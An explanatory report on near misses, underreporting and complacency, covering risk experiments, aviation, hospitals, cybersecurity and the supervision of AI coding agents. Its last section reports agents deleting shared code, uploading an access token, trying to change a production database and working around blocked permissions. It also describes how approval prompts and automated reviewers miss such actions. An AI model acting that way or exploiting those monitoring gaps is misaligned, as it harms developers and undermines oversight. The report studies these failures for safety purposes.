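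However, according to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, people who hear a near miss described in alarming terms take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss. The 2015 experiment fits this reading. Its participants took fewer precautions after a harmless near miss than after one with salient damage, and fewer than people who knew of no near miss. On this evidence, writing "the agent almost deleted the production database" in a report may prevent false reassurance without making anyone more careful than they were before.

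These experiments are good evidence that the description causes the difference, because the researchers controlled who read what. They are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be at work. A student deciding about an imaginary house doesn't have colleagues who might object or customers to lose. A software team can also check the transcript, the stored record of what the agent did, to see why a harmful command failed. "It held" is a fair description if a permission check blocked the command, but the team was lucky if the command failed because the agent mistyped the database's name.

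### What a small sample leaves out

People can become overconfident without any near misses, because they have not yet experienced the rare bad outcome. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds of each gamble on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and learned the odds by pressing them as often as they liked before choosing one for real money.

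In one gamble, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. The risky option was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Students typically pressed each button only about seven times. The chance of pressing the risky button seven times without seeing the loss is

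0.9^7 ≈ 48%

so nearly half of such samples make the risky button look free. Among the 25 students who learned this gamble by experience, 12 saw the loss less often than its true odds implied, which in ten presses or fewer means never. All 12 chose the risky button, compared with six of the other 13. In a similar gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the win. Rarer outcomes are easier still to miss. Seven presses have a 93% chance of missing a 1% outcome.

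Small samples can also give people different impressions of the same risk. Someone who sees the loss once in seven presses has seen it 14% of the time, which is more than its true rate, while those who never see it have seen a rate of 0%. Suppose 50 engineers each supervise 200 sessions of an agent that causes an obvious incident once in 1,000 sessions. About 41 of them will never see an incident. An engineer who sees one has experienced five times the true rate and may seem alarmist to colleagues. If the engineers pool their records, the combined 10,000 sessions should contain about ten incidents, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

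Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent presses influenced students' final choices more than earlier ones. The average results from the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while those from the first half predicted 59%. Relying on recent presses also gives rare events less weight, since the last few presses seldom include one.

Critics replied that the whole gap might be sampling error, meaning that people correctly weigh what they saw but saw too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even without sampling error. Pooling records corrects for small samples, but if people also discount rare events they know about, a team needs to settle its rule for granting permissions before a period without incidents begins. The students also saw the result of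 every press, whereas engineers can miss an incident.

Insurance customers behave in a similar way with their own money. The University of Georgia's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters* describes research on about a million policies from a publicly backed Florida insurer. After larger catastrophic losses, customers bought more cover by choosing lower deductibles at renewal. After small losses, they tended to underestimate the risk. Some of the change in demand could be reasonable, since a storm can show homeowners how well their roofs hold up.

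### Rockets and drug companies

Organizations can overlook near misses despite having records, specialists and procedures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of the global orbital launch industry, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge from failures faded more slowly. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai compared two shuttle flights. Foam damaged a booster on Atlantis in 2002, but the mission counted as a success and drew little follow-up. After foam destroyed Columbia, investigators recommended 29 changes.

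The statistical result is less reliable than the example. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) list the launch study among several that predict each outcome from an organization's running totals of successes and failures. They applied this kind of model to simulated records of 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure. The results showed apparent learning from failure, although the simulation included no learning.

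The cause is how the totals grow. Between one failure and the next, the failure total stays fixed while the success total rises, and each stretch ends, by definition, in a failure. Within every stretch, more past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. To fit the whole record, the model then assigns past failures the opposite effect, as if each one made the next attempt safer. The totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable. Results that should pass it by chance 5% of the time passed closer to half the time.

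Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch study, and they note that other controls can weaken the problem. When they applied a safer method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely. The launch study is therefore weak support for the idea that a failed agent deployment will make the next one safer. Rocket launches are also unusually easy to learn from, because a lost rocket is expensive, public and hard to mistake for a success.

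An accident can make an organization more careful, but the effect may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new boxed warning. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing, and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

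Patents and trials measure where a company directs its effort, but they are weak evidence of how safe its drugs are. Some of the extra testing may also have come from regulators' demands. The study does show that attention can drift back after an accident without any new evidence that the danger has passed. The causes the researchers name include staff turnover, reorganization, new executives and pressure from investors, as well as complacency after a long period without serious errors. A software team can forget in the same way when the two engineers who cleaned up after a bad agent run move to another project. Their successors may inherit the agent's permissions without knowing why anyone had once restricted them, and without ever having judged the agent to be safe.

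### Which close calls airlines learned from

Airlines systematically collect data on near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 to examine which events preceded safety improvements. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines heeded events such as fire on board and ice on the wings, but not events such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stopped.

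An accident at Burbank, California, shows the risk of waiting for a crash before treating a type of event as dangerous. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed after a steep, fast approach, ran through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a gas station. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that this kind of approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for a 737. Investigators thought a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident. Earlier landings of this kind had therefore depended on a margin the pilots did not control.

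Near-miss counts can be interpreted in more than one way, however. Georgetown University also describes a month of tracking data from four airports, where no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most such events, 21 among 253,360 encounters between aircraft, or about one in 12,000. Memphis had only five among 16,433, or about one in 3,300, though five events are too few for a precise rate. The researchers also ask whether frequent close encounters, even when measured with more data, are a sign of danger or of controllers who are skilled at handling aircraft close together.

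A similar doubt applies to the main finding. Airlines may have failed to improve after apparently harmless near misses because they overlooked a warning, or because some of those events really were harmless and left nothing to fix. The study can show which events preceded improvement, but it is less able to show which ones should have. Airlines also have decades of accidents from which to learn what a dangerous event looks like, while teams running AI agents have far fewer incidents to learn from. Such a team will probably recognize a deleted database as a warning, but it may overlook an agent that works around a blocked permission and then completes the task correctly, even though the same behaviour could do real damage in a different task.

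### When relaxing is reasonable

Francisco Polidoro, one of the drug study's researchers, says that a period without serious errors does not justify weakening an organization's focus on safety. Taken literally, this goes too far, since good experience can be a reason to drop precautions that exist only because people did not yet know how dangerous something was. The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2015) makes this case in a column on near misses. He suggests that people read a near miss as a warning when they already know that the behaviour often causes accidents. When they do not know how dangerous it is, they read the near miss as reassurance, and they can be right to do so.

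Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance that a storm damages the house is either 5% or 40%, and considers both equally likely, so the average risk is 22.5%. Three storms then pass without damage, which has an 86% probability at the lower risk and a 22% probability at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the house has the higher risk falls from 50% to about 20%, and the average risk for the next storm falls to 12%. That drop can justify a larger deductible but not cancelling the insurance, because a 12% risk remains. If an engineer had already inspected the house and reliably put the risk at 40%, the three storms should barely change that estimate.

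Near misses are hard to interpret because each one is evidence both that close calls are more frequent and that they are less likely to do harm. The risk of harm in a session is the rate of close calls multiplied by the chance that a close call does harm. Suppose a team expects its agent to issue a dangerous command once in 10,000 sessions. The team has no idea how often such a command would do damage, so it starts with an average estimate of one half, which makes its estimated risk 1 in 20,000 per session. In the next 1,000 sessions, the agent issues ten dangerous commands, and none does damage.

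The team has learned that dangerous commands are less harmful than it feared. If it began by treating every possible chance of harm as equally likely, ten harmless cases lower the average from 1/2 to 1/12. But it has also learned that such commands come about once in 100 sessions, so the estimated risk is now

1/100 × 1/12 = 1/1,200

which is nearly 17 times as high as before. A team that notices only the ten good outcomes will relax when it should do the opposite. Had it known all along that one session in 100 contained a dangerous command, the same ten outcomes would have lowered its estimate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,200, and some relaxation would have been justified. NASA's O-rings were closer to the first case, since nobody had expected any erosion.

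Even a correct estimate of risk holds only for the conditions that produced it. Sandman points out that every nurse has seen breaches of infection control that infected nobody, and that many conclude such breaches are rarely harmful. They are right about most of the germs they encounter, but wrong when a patient has Ebola.

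## Hospitals and computer security: how many incidents go unrecorded

Hospital staff use an incident reporting system to record some of the harm that hospitals do to patients. Medical charts also contain signs of harm, such as an antidote or an abnormal lab result, even if nobody thought of it as an incident. Researchers can measure the share of incidents that get reported by searching charts for harm and then looking for the same events in the reporting system. The software team in the earlier examples had to guess this share.

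### Harm that left a trace only in the chart

The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made this comparison for Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. It randomly sampled 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened their records for signs of harm, such as a diagnosis absent on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 cases with such signs and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

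For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators described each harmful event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any of its reporting systems had recorded it. Hospitals responded about 293 events and had recorded 40 of them (14%). Some hospitals may have failed to find old reports or been unwilling to release them, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient (11%).

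The investigators also asked hospital administrators why the other events were missing. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all events as something to report. Often there was no visible error, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so frequently that staff were used to it. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. Another 25% of events were of a type that staff usually report but had not reported this time.

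These figures allow a rough estimate of the two rates that determine how much harm a log records. If the administrators were right, staff recognized about 38% of the harm as reportable (the detection rate) and reported a little over a third of what they recognized (the reporting rate), so 14% of the harm was reported. Persuading staff to report everything they recognized would have raised that share to 38% at most. To capture the rest, hospitals would have had to change what staff regarded as harm. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report.

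Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals…*, found even less reporting at three large hospitals with well-established safety programs. Trained reviewers searched 795 charts for "triggers", such as an order to stop a drug, and checked whether each one resulted from harm to the patient, which a physician then had to confirm. This method found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four. Eight of the events in the study were fatal, but none of those four was a death.

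The three counts add up to 393, the study's total, so it is unclear how the researchers treated events that more than one method found. But a separate check at one of the hospitals gave similar results. A team there read everything available about the patients. Of the patients the team found had been harmed, the trigger method identified 95% and staff reports identified none.

The two studies are not fully independent, because HHS OIG's nurses used a modified version of the same trigger tool. All of Classen's coauthors also had ties to the institute that developed the tool and paid for part of their study. Neither study was limited to preventable harm, so harm that appeared in charts but not in reports was not necessarily the result of a mistake. But charts omit harm that nobody wrote down, and Classen and colleagues note that studies that observe care directly find even more harm.

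### An intrusion from break-in to public disclosure

Computer security has no equivalent of the medical chart, because skilled intruders try to leave no trace of what they did. Nobody knows what share of all intrusions is recorded, but there are figures for most of the stages at which an intrusion can go unrecorded.

For an incident to be recorded, somebody first has to notice it. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers who had got inside a company. If a company reviews its security log every quarter, a typical spy who broke in on the first day of the quarter would still be undetected at the review, and the company would record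 a quarter without incidents.

Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives attackers lasting access, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, and when such a company finds the intruder, it can no longer see how the break-in began. Hospitals could run a retrospective review, a search of old records for incidents that people missed when they happened, only because they had kept the charts. Deleting logs or transcripts early limits what such a review can find.

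Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, which may well be the longest. A rising median can therefore reflect better detection, because a company that discovers a year-old intrusion pushes the figure up. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers.

The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations. An outside party alerted them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%, for example by demanding a ransom. Until they were told, nearly half of these organizations could truthfully have said that they had found no sign of a break-in.

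Next, somebody has to recognize a suspicious event as part of an attack. There is no good figure for how often people fail to do so, but *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a common way it happens. One criminal group gets in through something minor, such as a malicious advertisement, and hands its access to a second group that deploys ransomware. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security analyst who closes the first alert as routine malware has noticed the attack without recognizing it. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent, although analysts will then spend more of their time on alerts that turn out to be unimportant.

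The best source on the stages inside a company is the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), which covered 2,112 businesses. Of these, 81% said they tell their directors about an incident, or would, and 62% said they keep an internal record, or would. Businesses probably do both less often than they say, since 45% had no response plan, written guidance or assigned roles for handling an incident.

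If the answers are roughly right, directors hear about some attacks that are never logged. Even if the directors handle these attacks well, a new security manager who reads the log two years later will see fewer attacks than the directors remember, and may loosen a control that the directors would have kept.

In the survey, 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one externally, and many of those told only an IT provider. Of the 204 businesses that told anyone besides an IT provider, 26% told a bank or card company, the most common answer. Another 6% told the police and 2% told the data-protection regulator. Since 1,026 businesses in the sample had identified a breach or attack, roughly one in a hundred of them went to the police.

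Businesses often have good reason not to report incidents. The survey counts attempted attacks, most of them phishing emails, and the median cost of a company's most disruptive incident was zero. Of the businesses that did not report, 72% said the incident was not significant enough, and another 10% did not know whom to tell. But each business judges significance from only its own few incidents, and an email that looks trivial to one company may be part of a campaign that only pooled records would reveal.

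The last stage is public disclosure. US companies must disclose attacks that do material damage to their business, but investors can rarely discover an attack for themselves. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month when a withheld attack came to light, the company's shares lost about 3.6% of their value, compared with 0.7% for disclosed attacks. Amir and colleagues interpret this as evidence that managers withhold the more severe attacks.

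Investors may also have punished the concealment itself, in which case part of the difference is unrelated to severity. But the comparison leaves out withheld attacks that nobody exposed.

Multiplying these percentages into one overall rate would be wrong because they describe different groups. Mandiant's clients had serious break-ins, most of the British businesses had received phishing emails, and Amir and colleagues studied listed US companies. The figures do show that incidents are lost at every stage measured, so an organization that improves one stage may still have a nearly empty log.

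### Why better monitoring can raise the count

In the British survey, 69% of large businesses identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those in the smallest category. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that small businesses may find fewer because they monitor less. Large businesses also have more employees to receive phishing emails and more assets worth stealing, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from monitoring.

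Hospitals provide a cleaner example because HHS OIG repeated its study with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, or 39 per 100 patients, the same rate as in 2008. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) reports that the share of events hospitals failed to capture fell from 86% to 49% over the same decade. For a further 16%, it was unclear whether the hospital had captured the event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 of 266 events, or 35%.

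Applying these shares to 39 events per 100 patients gives about 5 recorded events per 100 patients in 2008 and about 14 in 2018. Someone who saw only the hospitals' records would have concluded that harm had more than doubled, when it had hardly changed. Part of the increase comes from the second study also counting events captured by other surveillance systems. An organization can make the same mistake if it adds a new source to its incident log and then compares this year's total with last year's.

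Suppose an AI agent causes 100 incidents a month, and the team's monitor catches 5% of them. The team then installs a monitor that catches 40%, and its log goes from 5 incidents a month to 40. Another team runs an equally risky agent with the old monitor and logs 5. A manager who compares the logs will conclude that the first team's agent has become dangerous and that the second team deserves more autonomy. If the manager also rewards low counts, the first team has a reason to switch the new monitor off.

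If the first team kept last month's transcripts, it can check what happened by running the new monitor over them. If the monitor finds about 40 incidents there too, the agent has not become worse. This won't work if the new monitor needs information that nobody stored.

A fairer comparison between the two teams would use a random sample of sessions that people review in full, whatever the logs contain. HHS OIG did this with patients, but harm was common among them. If an agent causes one incident in 1,000 sessions, a random sample of 780 sessions will contain fewer than one incident on average. With less work, a team could adapt the trigger method by screening many sessions for simple warning signs, such as a denied permission or a deleted file, and having people read only the sessions that contain one. However, this review will miss any incident without a warning sign, just as the log did.

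A high count still isn't reassuring in itself, because a team with good monitoring may have a bad agent. Ten of the 34 administrators in the 2012 hospital study said their data could be hard to interpret, for example because a rise in reports might mean more harm or better reporting.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Hospitals may leave incidents unrecorded because they worry that a written report could be used in a lawsuit. HHS OIG thought some hospitals might have withheld documents from its 2012 study for the same reason. A 2005 US law protects the information hospitals give to specialized patient safety organizations, to make candid reporting less risky. But the protection also makes the reports harder to count, and HHS OIG had to leave out everything hospitals had told these organizations when it examined external reporting in 2025.

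Reputation matters more to companies with shareholders. A manager who expects a bad attack to lower the share price has a reason to stay silent about it. Mandiant argues that poor logs can also hurt a company, because it cannot prove what an intruder took and may have to disclose the worst case. This argument applies only if the intrusion comes to light, and Mandiant has an interest in making it because it sells security services.

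The effect of fear of blame is harder to judge. It is not among the main reasons in HHS OIG's 2012 study, but those reasons came from administrators, not from the nurses and doctors who had not reported events. When staff failed to report a familiar type of event, administrators suspected that they lacked time or assumed a colleague would report it. Both explanations are easier for an administrator to give than saying that staff are afraid of management. Still, the many events that staff did not regard as harm would have gone unreported even in a hospital where nobody feared blame.

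### What disclosure rules change

Governments often respond to underreporting by making reports compulsory. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found some evidence that managers were inclined to trade on their knowledge of a cyberattack before disclosing it when disclosure depended more on their own judgement. They were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report the attack. Clear rules therefore seem to influence what managers do about attacks they know of, but the study does not show that such rules lead companies to discover more attacks.

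In hospitals, mandatory reporting has worked poorly. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the 2018 sample, federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that fail to report certain infections, yet hospitals reported only four of the nine infections covered by its rules. They reported one of the eight events that states required them to report. Two of the events missing from the state systems had contributed to a patient's death.

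Maxwell thinks confusion about the rules probably contributed to underreporting. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Clearer definitions might help in cases like this.

Defining which events to report does not help when a hospital's own system never records them. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* found that about 12% of harmful events in the 2008 sample met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all events to the states. The hospitals' own reporting systems had not identified most of the missing events, so a stricter penalty for failing to report them would have changed little.

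US rules on disclosing cyberattacks have become more specific since the first study by Amir and colleagues. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Because the company makes that decision, managers keep some of the discretion that earlier guidance gave them.

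The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, goes further for companies in sectors such as energy and health care. They will have to report substantial incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But these duties depend on a final rule that was due in autumn 2025 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) gave September 2026 as the new target. The rule was still unpublished on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that it might finally be taking shape, so there was no record yet of how companies behave under it.

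Even after the rule takes effect, the 72 hours will start only once a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If an intruder stays hidden for 393 days, the company misses no deadline during that time. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents have the same limit.

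## Coding agents: how users relax supervision as sessions go well

The developer who gave a coding agent its task is usually the first person who could notice that it has done something wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this supervision works in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In manual mode, the general default until August 2026, the agent waits for the developer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Developers who tire of this can click "don't ask again" or write standing rules, for example that any command starting with "python" may run. A Python script can do almost anything the developer could, so that one rule removes most of the protection.

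Full auto-approval removes the remaining approval prompts, so the agent runs every command immediately, with whatever access the developer has. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour lists actions of the kind a user could refuse at a prompt. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, one uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

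A sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, protects the developer without needing anyone's attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox by default and asks permission only to act outside it. Its "Full Access" mode removes both the sandbox and the permission requests.

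### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Among Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

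The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

The study compares users with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was a heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use full auto-approval and 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% of new users to 40% of experienced ones, although nobody has changed their habits. Claude Code also had approval prompts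 on by default at the time of the study, so some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

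### Learning from good sessions

Users may be relaxing supervision because the agents have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who know their subject also seem to delegate more. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical prompt led to about five agent actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often.

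But a session counted as a success here if an AI model reading the transcript judged that it achieved what the user wanted. In the expertise study, the strictest measure also required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code, but a session that leaked a password could still meet it.

If users were adjusting to risk, they would also give agents more freedom on some kinds of work than on others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about eleven activities, from documentation to security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation came from neither, so developers may still adjust to particular tasks in ways that the averages don't show.

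In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on developers' own descriptions of their habits and can't show what caused the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users become more careful when they hear about problems.

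### Approving without reading

Anthropic's best-known figure on approval fatigue is the share of permission prompts that users approve, which it first put at 93% and later, when it made auto mode the default, at 97%. This share alone is weak evidence of how attentive users are, because a user who rejects 3% of prompts at random has the same approval rate as one who reads every prompt and rejects only the 3% that should be rejected. High approval rates can also occur without fatigue, as with OpenAI's automated reviewer, which approves around 99% of requests.

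Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. They may, but a plan proposes how to do the work, and people can have many reasons to want it done differently.

An experiment gives much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

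The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Some of the decline could also be a selection effect, if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain as justified trust. Fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that dangerous ones are rare, although by the rule of three up to about 6% could still be dangerous, but they don't show whether the command on the screen is safe, which the tester could have checked by reading it.

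Research on older kinds of automation makes the result less surprising. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for when people monitoring an automated system check it too little and therefore miss its failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A developer who answers email while an agent works is in that position. A later paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, notes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable.

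Relaxed supervision can make an agent look as if it has improved more than it has. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 50. A better version makes only 25, but the supervisor now pays less attention and catches one. Uncaught mistakes have fallen by about half, from 50 to 24, but the supervisor knows only about the caught ones, which have fallen from 50 to 1.

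*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 people as they repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from AI agents. They were reviewing finished code, not permission prompts. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same codebases, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

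Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the rise in approvals and fall in comments better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But fewer comments are weak evidence of less careful inspection, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on. If the agents' code had improved, approvals would have risen and comments fallen even if reviewers had stayed fully attentive. The study did not measure code quality, so it shows a change within individual reviewers but not the reason for it.

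### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic prefers a third explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when needed. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns supports this, since users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

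Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

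Users do seem to be watching, mostly to keep the work on track. This supervision is useful, and may well produce better software than approving hundreds of commands one by one, but it works less well against actions that take only a second. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but anyone who reads that it has uploaded a file is too late to prevent the upload.

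All three explanations can apply to the same developer, who might rightly trust an agent to write tests, watch it closely while it redesigns a module, and approve its requests for network access without reading them. Wu and colleagues found a similar split. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, about the same share as among less careful reviewers.

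### Brandwine's case against constant approval

In a June 2026 interview for Lyons's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, and connected this decline to normalization of deviance. Amazon would still use human approval, but only where it is absolutely needed.

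The decline in Anthropic's experiment supports him, but it is the smaller part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or more breaks would not have made the prompts effective. The content of the prompts may be partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are just a raw command on a single line.

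The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing…* describes the controls Amazon uses instead. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and the system generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does.

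The fixed rules are the strongest part of this, because they work as well on the thousandth command as on the first. Personal responsibility may make people think harder before they deploy an agent, but people can't be held responsible for a leak that hasn't been found. How well rules work also depends on who writes them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI model.

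Anthropic and OpenAI now both use a second AI model to handle routine approvals. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

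Replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer probably makes most users safer, since few of them were reading the prompts. It also interrupts them less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval and three did with the automated reviewer. A user who sees three questions in 10,000 actions learns very little about how often the agent tries something it shouldn't, or how often the reviewer wrongly allows it.

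### What a session does not show

During a session, a developer can see that a test fails, that the agent has changed more files than it should have, or that it says it has finished when half the work is missing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure what data an agent used or what else it did out of view.

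Some of the worst outcomes leave nothing for the user to observe. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can expose a secret, such as a password, just by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code it produces. The session ends with passing tests and a satisfied user, and an attacker may use the password weeks later. Even a developer who reads every approval prompt can miss a dangerous action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains.

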